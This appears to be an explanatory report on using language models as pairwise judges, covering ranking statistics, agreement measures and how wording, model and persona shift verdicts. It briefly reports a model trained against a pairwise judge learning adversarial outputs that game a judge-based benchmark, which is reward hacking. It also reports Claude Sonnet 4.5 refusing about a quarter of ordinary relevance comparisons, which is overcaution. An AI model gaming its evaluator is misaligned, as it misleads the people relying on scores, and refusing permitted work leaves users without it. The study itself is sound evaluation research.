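# Language models as judges of pairwise comparisons: variation from wording, model and persona, and biases that averaging leaves in place

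## What does a language model do when it judges a pair?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots run on LLMs. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also used LLMs as evaluators by showing a model two pieces of text, usually two answers to the same question, and asking which is better. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model is the judge, and its output on one pair (first, second or tie) is its verdict.

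*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and was the first systematic study of the method. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive, so the team tested whether a model could replace the raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They then checked how often GPT-4, an OpenAI model, picked the same answer as a person. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

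By 2026, models often compare items other than chatbot answers. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes that conferences have a model compare submitted papers so that the borderline ones get extra human reviews. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) describes a system that ranks papers from such comparisons and accepts those above a cut-off. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) applies pairwise comparison to 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models decide which of two campaign advertisements is more negative, or which of two statements in a congressional hearing is more of a performance.

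A judge's verdicts are also used to train other models. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a judge first learns to predict human preferences about privacy, then compares every pair within a group of answers from the model in training, which takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. The results serve as the reward. A judge's mistakes matter more here than in a ranking, because the trained model can learn to exploit them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model trained against a pairwise judge learned to write adversarial outputs that did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that also relies on an LLM judge.

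### One comparison from start to finish

One example in Zheng and colleagues is a school arithmetic problem that asks how much Benjamin pays for five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The books cost $280 in total, so both answers in the pair, $115 and $295, are wrong.

The judge receives one continuous text containing an instruction, the question, answer A and answer B, in that order. In their default version of the instruction, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation and finishes with a letter in a fixed format: A, B, or C for a tie. Ordinary code extracts the letter, and later calculations use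 only that letter.

GPT-4 chose B. Its explanation gave the correct subtotals ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295, the figure in the answer it was grading. When GPT-4 was given the problem on its own, it got $280. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures dropped to 6 when it was told to solve the problem before grading. They dropped to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and the researchers pasted that solution into the grading prompt.

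Leading models no longer get sums like this wrong, but reasoning before the verdict still helps. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models with and without a reasoning stage. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and nearly doubled the computation. Without reasoning, putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took eight times the computation.

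The order in which the two items appear can affect the result. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They counted anything else as a tie. Assigning the order at random takes half as many runs, and the effect of order evens out over many pairs, though not within any single pair.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a trial as a random procedure that takes a question, two responses, a prompt template and the judge's settings, and returns A, B or tie. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and normally draws from those probabilities, so the same input can produce different verdicts on different runs. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) counts a model and its prompt template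 together as one judge. This report uses "judge" for the model alone and "wording" for the phrasing of the instruction, so that their effects can be considered separately.

### From verdicts to a ranking

With two competitors the arithmetic is trivial. The win rate is the number of pairs that one of them wins, divided by the number of pairs. With fifty competitors win rates become misleading, because a system that has met mostly weak opponents looks strong. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives this as the reason why Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every item *i* a strength θ, and sets

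$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Suppose X beats Y in 75% of verdicts, odds of 3 to 1, and Y beats Z in two thirds, odds of 2 to 1. Only differences in strength matter, so we can set Z's strength to 0. Then Y's strength is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and X's is ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Nobody has compared X with Z, but the odds multiply to 6 to 1, so the formula gives X a 6/(6 + 1), or about 86%, chance of beating Z.

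Real data never fit perfectly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes that this is an ordinary logistic regression. *ProReviewer* (2026), which compares systems that write peer reviews, counts a tie as half a win for each side. It reports strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. For how actionable the reviews are, its own system scores 1127 and the weakest rival 908. That 219-point lead gives its system about a 78% chance of winning a comparison between the two.

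The method also works without comparing every pair. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) recovered a good ranking of papers from fewer than 2% of the possible pairs. For a thousand papers, which form 499,500 pairs, that would be fewer than 10,000 comparisons.

All this assumes that the items lie on a single line from worse to better, but judges' preferences do not always fit one. Bradley-Terry produces a ranking even when they don't. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 7.6% of samples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and in 10.8% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

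### Comparing a pair or scoring each item

The alternative is to show the judge one item at a time and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. This takes less computation, because the number of calls grows with the number of items, whereas comparing every pair takes a number of calls that grows with the square. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* reports that pairwise comparison took six times as long in one training set-up.

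Models are known to use rating scales badly when they score items separately. Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 on a nine-point scale. Human raters have a similar problem, which is one reason social scientists turned to pairwise comparisons, where raters don't have to agree on what an 8 means. Zheng and colleagues expected separate scores to miss small differences between answers and to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

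But comparisons amplify small differences, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of MT-Bench answers, recorded which answer each of four judges preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering tone without changing its content. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and in about 9% under separate scoring. In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, so a tie was correct. The judges gave equal scores to 85–93% of these pairs when scoring the answers separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them, although the instructions allowed ties. Similarly, Yagubyan found that two OpenAI judges kept picking winners between answers whose average scores differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

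Licht and colleagues correct the separate scores by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so that 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 becomes 7.6. After this correction, separate scoring ranked the texts at least as well as pairwise judging, but it was not better on every measure. For the congressional statements, with Qwen-2.5-72B as judge and five examples in the prompt, the weighted scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human ranking, against 0.56 for pairs, but their typical numerical error was larger, 0.29 against 0.19.

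Pairwise judging can still be useful despite these limits, and much of the field depends on it. But a single verdict shows which item the judge leans toward and almost nothing about how strongly.

### What goes into a verdict

The size is visible in the probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the verdict will be "first", the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)): zero when the judge is evenly split, about 1.1 at 75%, negative when it leans to the second item. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, writes a judge's output as a sum of effects of the item, the wording, the model and so on. The same idea, for one pair, gives

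$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = q + b + m + w + r + e$$

- *q* is the true quality gap, positive if the first item really is better. In practice human comparisons usually stand in for it.
- *b* is the shared bias, a push in one direction that all the models, wordings and personas in use have in common. Position bias, verbosity bias and sycophancy bias are the usual suspects.
- *m* is the model effect: how far this particular judge departs from the other judges on this pair.
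- *w* is the wording effect, the shift that comes from phrasing the same instruction in one way and not another.
- *r* is the persona effect. A persona is a role that the user tells the judge to adopt, such as sceptic or domain expert.
- *e* is random noise, which differs between identical calls. The judge samples its explanation afresh each time, and a different explanation changes the odds of the final letter.

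If the last five terms were all zero, *q* would be the difference between two strengths and the formula would be the Bradley-Terry model. When they aren't all zero, the fitted strengths include any parts of them that don't cancel, so the ranking partly reflects how well the items suit the judge.

Yagubyan repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with each of the two judges, which gives an idea of the noise. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for their question. That probably overstates *e*, because the order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, and the pairs were close by design. Turning off random sampling reduced the inconsistency in Yagubyan's test but didn't remove it. Messing also points out that a judge that always outputs its most probable letter only hides how uncertain the choice was.

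Variance is the part of the error that changes from sample to sample and shrinks when independent samples are averaged. Bias is the average error, which remains however many samples are averaged. Whether a term counts as variance or bias depends on what one resamples. Averaging a thousand calls to one model with one wording and one persona averages out only *e*, so *m*, *w* and *r* act as biases of that set-up. Varying the model, the wording and the persona turns these three into variance as well, while *b* remains a bias.

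For example, suppose the second item is better (*q* = −0.4) and the judges share a bias toward the first (*b* = +0.7). In one call, the other four terms are +0.2, −0.5, +0.1 and −0.3. The total is −0.2, so the judge correctly favors the second item, but only by luck. Averaging over many models, wordings and personas removes those four terms and leaves *q* + *b* = +0.3, a consistent preference for the worse item.

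We cannot separate *q* from *b* using the verdicts alone, because both stay the same across samples. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts. The simulated judges, unlike the simulated human raters, gave extra credit for length. The standard statistics counted that credit as signal, and the averaged scores passed every conventional check of agreement with the human raters. The bias showed up only in a direct test of whether the gap between judge and human scores grew with length.

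The sum omits interactions between its terms, and these matter in practice. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which studied scores rather than pairs, attributes 8.7% of the variation in scores to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the interaction between the two. A prompt that makes one model harsher can have no effect on another, so a wording effect measured on one judge may not carry over to others.

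### Agreement beyond chance

Studies of judges mostly report agreement: the share of pairs on which two judges, or a judge and a person, choose the same item. Raw agreement flatters raters who both favour one option, since they would often coincide even if they ignored the content. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

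Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance level gives 0. Here are two cases with 100 pairs each and no ties.

| | Both choose first | Both choose second | They differ | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater chooses first 50 times | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Each rater chooses first 80 times | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |

In the second row, two raters who answered at random but with the same lean toward "first" would both say "first" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and "second" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, so the same 80% agreement is much weaker evidence that the raters really agree. For comparison, Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

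Kappa corrects for a shared preference for the first position because that preference affects how often each rater says "first". It may not correct for a shared preference for longer answers. If the longer answer comes first in half of the pairs, both raters' totals look balanced, and kappa counts all the agreement caused by length as genuine.

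## How often does the verdict change when only the wording changes?

A judge's verdict can change when someone rewords the instruction, but it can also change when the same prompt is repeated. Measuring the effect of wording therefore starts with measuring how often the verdict changes on an identical prompt.

### The same prompt, repeated

Yagubyan measures self-contradiction with the flip rate. If a judge compares the same pair *N* times and returns its most common verdict *n* times, then

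$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{n}{N}$$

A pair that comes out 45 to 5 over 50 runs has a flip rate of 10%. Yagubyan's average flip rate was 13.6% across 29 questions and two small OpenAI judges, but few individual questions had a rate close to that. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Roughly a third of the questions never flipped, while for each judge 8 of the 29 flipped in more than 20% of runs. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 44% of runs, which is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome.

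The unstable questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. Verdicts on knowledge and role-play questions flipped in under 5% of runs. The two judges weren't always unstable in the same categories. On ethics questions, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts flipped 27% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. Each category had only two to four questions, so these differences may not appear in a larger sample.

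Two runs disagree with each other more often than either one departs from the usual verdict. With a flip rate of 10% and no ties, one run gives the usual verdict and the other doesn't in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.

Noise also makes a judge look less accurate than it is. Wei and colleagues model it as a probability *f* that the judge's underlying decision comes out reversed. If the underlying decision matches the human choice in a share *a* of pairs, the observed share is

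$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

With *a* = 80% and *f* = 10%, the observed agreement is 74%. Solving the formula for *a* recovers the 80%, and Wei and colleagues do this before they measure a judge's biases.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, can reduce these flips without eliminating them. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word. Yagubyan ran each comparison ten more times at temperature zero, and the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, which process requests in batches and can round their arithmetic differently from one run to the next. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

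The order of the answers may also cause flips, because it varied at random between runs in the main experiment. A judge that always picked the first answer would flip in about half the runs even at temperature zero, and the verdict on one question did flip in half the runs.

### Two wordings, ten questions

Yagubyan then tested wording on ten of the questions, one from each category. One instruction told the model to be an impartial judge, and the other asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Each judge ran each version 20 times per question. The majority verdict changed with the instruction on two of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or 25% of cases overall.

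The verdict changed in five of the 20 cases, which is a large effect, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Some verdicts would also have changed without any rewording. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 20 runs matches the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time, so two separate sets of 20 runs should disagree on roughly one case in 20. Wording probably explains most of the five changes, but not necessarily all. The step-by-step instructions may also have changed how the judges worked, not just how the task was phrased.

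### Subtracting the noise

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured both noise and the effect of wording on the same items. It tested 25 judges from eight companies on 880 items with human labels. In the two pairwise tasks, the judge picks which of two passages is more relevant to a query about COVID-19, or which of two MT-Bench answers is better. In the other two tasks, it classifies a statement as correct or incorrect, or rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

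Each task has five differently worded instructions, and the judge sees every item twice under each of two of them. For the MT-Bench answers, for example, the judge picks the "better" response under one instruction and the response "of higher quality" under another. We can then compare how often the judge agrees with itself when the instruction is repeated and when it is reworded. The difference between the two rates measures the effect of rewording. On coherence, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same rating in 99.8% of repeats but in 79.2% of cases after a rewording, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

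This is the second version of the benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first, which had two faults. It always put the correct answer first, so a judge that chose A every time looked perfectly stable. One of its instructions also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so judges that answered correctly under both meanings appeared to contradict themselves. In the new version, every pair appears in both orders, and all instructions for a task use the same answers with the same meaning.

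The table shows the average cost for each task, in percentage points of agreement, and how far it varied between judges.

| Task | Possible answers | Average cost | Range across judges | Clearly above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 6.2 to 33.2 | Yes |
| Factual correctness | Yes or no | 5.7 | 1.2 to 14.0 | Yes |
| Better MT-Bench answer | A or B | 4.5 | 0 to 13.1 | No |
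| More relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 | −0.8 to 11.4 | No |

The last column shows whether each task's average effect was reliably larger than two points, the size below which Bellibatlu and colleagues decided an effect has no practical importance. All four tasks pass if the 25 judges are treated as independent evidence. But seven of the judges come from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods. Grouping the judges by company made the standard errors about one and a half times as large, and the two pairwise tasks no longer passed.

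The pairwise losses are still distinguishable from zero. Their standard errors imply a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5 points for the MT-Bench answers and 1 to 6 points for the passages. The two-point threshold is also a judgement call, and the team set it after seeing the first judge's results. With a five-point threshold, only coherence would have passed.

### Why noise can hide the effect of wording

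The subtraction has a side effect. Suppose the judge says "first" with probability *p* under one wording and *p′* under another, and never declares a tie. The chance that two runs agree across wordings is *pp′* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p′*). If we subtract this from the average agreement between repeats, almost everything cancels:

$$\text{cost of rewording} = (p - p')^2$$

This is a special case of a formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues. Since a square can't be negative, the expected loss is above zero whenever the wording has any influence, so the team tested for a loss above two points rather than just above zero.

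The measured effect of rewording is a squared difference in probability, so it also depends heavily on temperature. Suppose rewording lowers the probability of "first" from 60% to 40% on some pair. At temperature zero, a judge that answers with a single letter always outputs the more likely one, so the verdict flips every time and the effect is 100 points. With ordinary random sampling, the effect for the same judge is 0.2² = 0.04, or 4 points. The judge is just as sensitive to the wording, but most of the disagreement now counts as noise.

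Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 24 of the 25 judges at temperature zero, but some were still very noisy. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its coherence rating only 67% of the time. The team excluded from its averages the 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task that had less than 90% agreement between repeats. Including them changes the pairwise averages by half a point or less.

The problem returned when the team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On the MT-Bench pairs, the effect of rewording appeared to fall from 8.1 points to 1.2. It looked smaller because agreement between repeats fell from 96.5% to 88.1%, while agreement across wordings fell less, from 89.6% to 86.9%. A small effect of rewording is therefore reassuring only when agreement between repeats is high.

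### Choosing a judge for stability

Some judges are much more stable than others. On the MT-Bench pairs, Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.4 points to rewording, while Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1. Size doesn't reliably predict stability, since the largest of three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters was not consistently the most stable. The evidence on newer models is mixed, and the team draws no general conclusion about them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, and it lost 6.2 points on coherence where Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 29.8. But Llama 4 Scout, which is also fairly recent, was the least stable of the 16.

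The benchmark includes no OpenAI model, few of the largest models and only English text. The team used a program to check that the instructions for a task require the same answers, but no person or independent model checked that they mean the same thing. All twenty instructions are public and most differ by a few words, so readers can compare their meanings themselves.

### Ratings under five wordings

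A larger experiment, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), found much more instability. The experiment covered 33 combinations of a dataset and a quality to judge, each with five models and five wordings, for a total of 825 conditions. The judge either answered yes or no, for instance on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, or gave a rating on a scale of up to ten points, so none of the conditions was pairwise. One wording was the original instruction for the task. Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four, and people reviewed them for changes of meaning.

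Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of ratings. Five runs with the same wording, at a temperature close to zero, gave a kappa of 0.89, while five different wordings gave an average of 0.40. The paper also puts this drop at 0.24 and doesn't explain the difference. Results varied widely by model and by the quality being judged. Kimi K2.5 was about as consistent across wordings (0.90) as across repeats when it rated whether an answer was grounded in the evidence, but kappa was 0.15 when GPT-oss-120B decided whether a reply was interesting.

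Raising the temperature reduced agreement as much as rewording did at a temperature near zero. At 0.7, a common setting, five runs with identical wording had a kappa of only 0.39, so someone who runs a judge at that temperature could see this much disagreement from chance alone.

Ten freelance annotators did better, reaching a kappa of 0.80 on 650 items. They used the same set of instructions, and at least three of them rated each item. Subasic and colleagues also cite earlier research in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement among annotators by about 0.1.

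The team looked for features of an instruction that consistently made models agree more, such as the role it gave the judge, its length and the layout of its criteria, but found none. Wordings that were closer in meaning didn't produce closer ratings either. This fits the interaction between prompt and judge described in the previous section. Since these results give no rule for choosing a good wording, the natural alternative is to average over several, and a later section covers what that gains.

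The sharp drop in kappa may overstate the effect of wording, partly because some of the variants change more than the wording. The original MT-Bench instruction lists six criteria, including helpfulness, depth and creativity. One variant replaces the list with accuracy and completeness, and another with clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A judge that scores a deep but unclear answer differently under these instructions is following them. Kappa on this task was 0.28, among the lowest in the experiment. For some of the summary ratings, one variant also gives the judge a reference summary that the others leave out.

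Kappa also falls when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge calls 95% of replies understandable under each of two wordings, and changes its answer on 8% of them. Agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Something similar seems to have happened on the yes-or-no tasks, where average kappas were low but the original wording gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time.

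Ratings on a scale were unstable. The original wording produced the majority rating in only 44% of cases, and in 41% no rating had a majority.

### How the results fit together

Rewording shifted results by only a few points in some of these experiments, but in others it changed as many as a quarter of all verdicts or made agreement collapse. Most of the difference probably comes from what the judges had to decide.

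Verdicts on close pairs flip more easily than verdicts on clear ones. Suppose a rewording shifts a judge's log-odds by 0.5 toward the second item. If the judge was 95% likely to say "first", it is now 92% likely, and the verdict will almost always be the same. If it was 55% likely, it is now 43% likely, and its usual verdict has flipped. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, with average scores above 9 out of 10. Bellibatlu and colleagues used MT-Bench pairs with a clear human majority, three quarters of them unanimous, and paired relevant passages with ones that a human assessor had rejected. Yagubyan's result of a quarter of verdicts is therefore compatible with Bellibatlu and colleagues' 3 to 5 points. A team comparing two versions of a strong model will mostly have close pairs, so it should expect a result closer to Yagubyan's, though nobody has measured this on a large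 set of close pairs with a baseline for noise.

A verdict also has more ways to change when the judge has more options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to two levels, high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect of rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point. Pairwise verdicts can therefore look steadier than they are. If a judge's confidence in the first answer drops from 95% to 60%, its usual verdict stays the same, but a similar shift on a five-point scale would often change the rating.

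The most puzzling result in Subasic and colleagues is that individual ratings changed a lot with the wording, but their agreement with people hardly changed. Three of their datasets have public human scores. Ratings under the original wording correlated with these scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, and the best of the five wordings reached 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49.

A new wording can change a judge's ratings without changing their correlation with human scores, for two reasons. First, correlation ignores a shift that affects every item equally. If the new wording makes the judge one point harsher on everything, every rating changes but the correlation stays the same. Second, the correlations are modest, so two wordings can be equally good on average and make their mistakes on different items. If two sets of ratings each have a correlation *r* with the human scores, their correlation with each other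 can lie anywhere between 2*r*² − 1 and 1, which for *r* = 0.49 is −0.52 to 1. Most teams validate a judge by checking its overall correlation with people, and that check doesn't show whether individual verdicts depend on the phrasing.

Changing the wording can also change how models rank, even where individual ratings are relatively steady. Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four models under each of the five wordings and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On everyday dialogues with the MT-Bench instruction, the ranking never changed (τ = 1), although individual ratings there were among the least stable. For the correctness of answers to reading-comprehension questions, individual ratings were steadier but τ was only 0.18. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third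 and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last.

The size of the gaps between the models probably explains this. Random changes in individual ratings mostly cancel out over 100 answers, so a clearly better model stays ahead. If four strong models all answer most of the questions correctly, their averages are nearly equal, and a few changed ratings can reorder them.

### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

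Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. A benchmark program may accept an answer only in one exact format, or it may compare the probabilities that a model gives to the option letters and ignore its written answer. If a new prompt leads the model to write "Fifty years" where the answer key has "50 years", a program that requires the exact format marks the correct answer wrong.

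In one study, researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both with the usual programs and with an LLM judge. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the programs scored it, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between rankings of four models under different templates was 0.30 with the programs and 0.92 with the judge.

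Two further results support the argument. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognizes equivalent expressions, the program's rankings were as stable as the judge's. Human annotators marked 3,600 of the answers, and their majority decisions agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92).

This is good evidence about the models that take the tests, but weak evidence about judges. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the judge's instruction fixed. Their judge was also given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it, which is much easier than deciding which of two essays is better.

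Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that if benchmarks use a judge for scoring to escape the effects of wording, someone still has to measure how sensitive the judge is to wording. They add that lenient scoring can't have inflated their results, because their judges choose from a small fixed set of answers and a strict program reads the output.

The second part of the reply is less convincing, because strict reading is what Hua and colleagues object to. Bellibatlu and colleagues count a judge's output as a disagreement when the program can't read it, which badly distorted one result. On the COVID-19 passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer about a quarter of the time, and its remaining output was unreadable in 33% of cases under one wording and 12% under the other. Its apparent loss of 15.8 points mostly reflects formatting, and the team left it out of the average. Gemma 4 31B, which the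 average does include, gave unreadable output on 9% of the same comparisons.

But formatting can't explain the main findings. Rewording had by far the largest effect on coherence, where less than 1% of each judge's output was unreadable. Mistral Medium almost always gave readable output on the pairwise tasks, but it still lost 6 points of agreement on the passages and 7 on the MT-Bench answers.

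## How much do the choice of model and the persona matter?

The choice of model usually matters more than the persona, which is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. In one large comparison, the best and worst judges differed by about 6 percentage points on one benchmark and over 30 on another. Personas mostly have small effects, with a few large exceptions, but most of the evidence on them comes from labels and grades rather than pairwise comparisons.

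### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. The models ranged from Mixtral 8x22B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every judge worked at temperature zero with the same instruction for comparing two answers. The pairs came from three benchmarks:

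- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons by human experts, who could also declare a tie.
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs from areas such as mathematics and coding, where the label depends on which answer is correct and not on which one people like.
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as the better one.

The table shows Cohen's kappa with the benchmark's labels for seven of the judges, and each judge's rank among the 21.

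| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) | 0.83 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7th) | 0.61 (9th) | 0.88 (5th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.44 (13th) | 0.63 (8th) | 0.89 (2nd) |
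| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, though the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all of them.

Part of the reason is that MT-Bench hardly separates the judges. Excluding ties, each of the 21 agreed with the human verdict on 79% to 85% of pairs. GPT-4 had already reached the top of that range in 2023, and human experts agree with each other no more often, so a better model has little room to score higher. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but on JudgeBench they improve from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61.

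When scores are this close, small differences produce large changes in rank. A kappa near 0.45 on 2,391 comparisons has a margin of error of about 0.03. The 13 judges ranked 5th to 17th on MT-Bench all score within 0.02 of 0.45, so the order of neighboring judges in that range means little.

The differences on JudgeBench are too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer in 96% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 66%, where guessing would get about 50%. On MT-Bench the same two judges were less than a point apart. Llama 3.3 70B matches people's preferences about as well as any other judge, but it often fails to identify which of two answers is wrong, so its MT-Bench score is a poor reason to choose it for comparing mathematical solutions.

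Some of the changes in rank may come from the models' settings. To keep the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that have it. Their list of settings shows no such limit for GPT-oss 120B, which rose from 12th to 6th on JudgeBench, or for MiniMax M2.7, which rose from 17th to 5th. Reasoning should help most on that benchmark. But Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 15th to 7th with its reasoning off, so the settings can't explain all of the changes.

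The percentages also leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them. The ties probably account for most of the gap of 34 to 41 points between the two on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't produce a gap that large. With three equally likely outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, and the judges with 85% agreement have kappas of about 0.5.

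Repeating the same prompt wouldn't have shown which judges were weak. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges that the team ran several times, with single runs matching its usual verdict on 99.5% of MT-Bench pairs, but it came 19th on JudgeBench.

### How often judges disagree with each other

Norman and colleagues compare each judge with the labels and not with the other judges, but their results still put a floor under the disagreement. If one judge is right on 96% of pairs and another on 66%, they must give different verdicts on about 30% or more. Equal accuracy sets no floor. Two judges that each match people on 84% of pairs without ties could agree on every pair, or they could differ on as many as 32% if they never made the same mistake. (Different models do make many of the same mistakes, as a later section explains.)

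Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, measured disagreement between judges directly and compared it with the effect of changing the prompt. Their judges labeled single replies instead of comparing pairs. Each judge read a conversation between a simulated user and a chatbot about a contested topic, then labeled the chatbot's last reply as agreeing with a claim, disagreeing with it, neutral, or refusing to engage.

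Four models labeled the same 300 conversations under the same instruction. Any two of them agreed on 78–90% of the conversations, and all four agreed on 70%. Most of the spread comes from Grok 4.2, which labeled 21% of the replies neutral, compared with 10–13% for the others. The other three (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B) agreed with each other in 87–90% of cases. Grok apparently had a higher threshold for labeling a reply as taking a side. The equivalent in pairwise judging would be a judge that declares more ties.

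The team then changed Qwen3.5's prompt to ask for a different output format and to have the model give its evidence and reasons before the label. Qwen3.5 gave the same label as before in 275 of 299 conversations (92%). Nogueira and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt matters less than changing the model.

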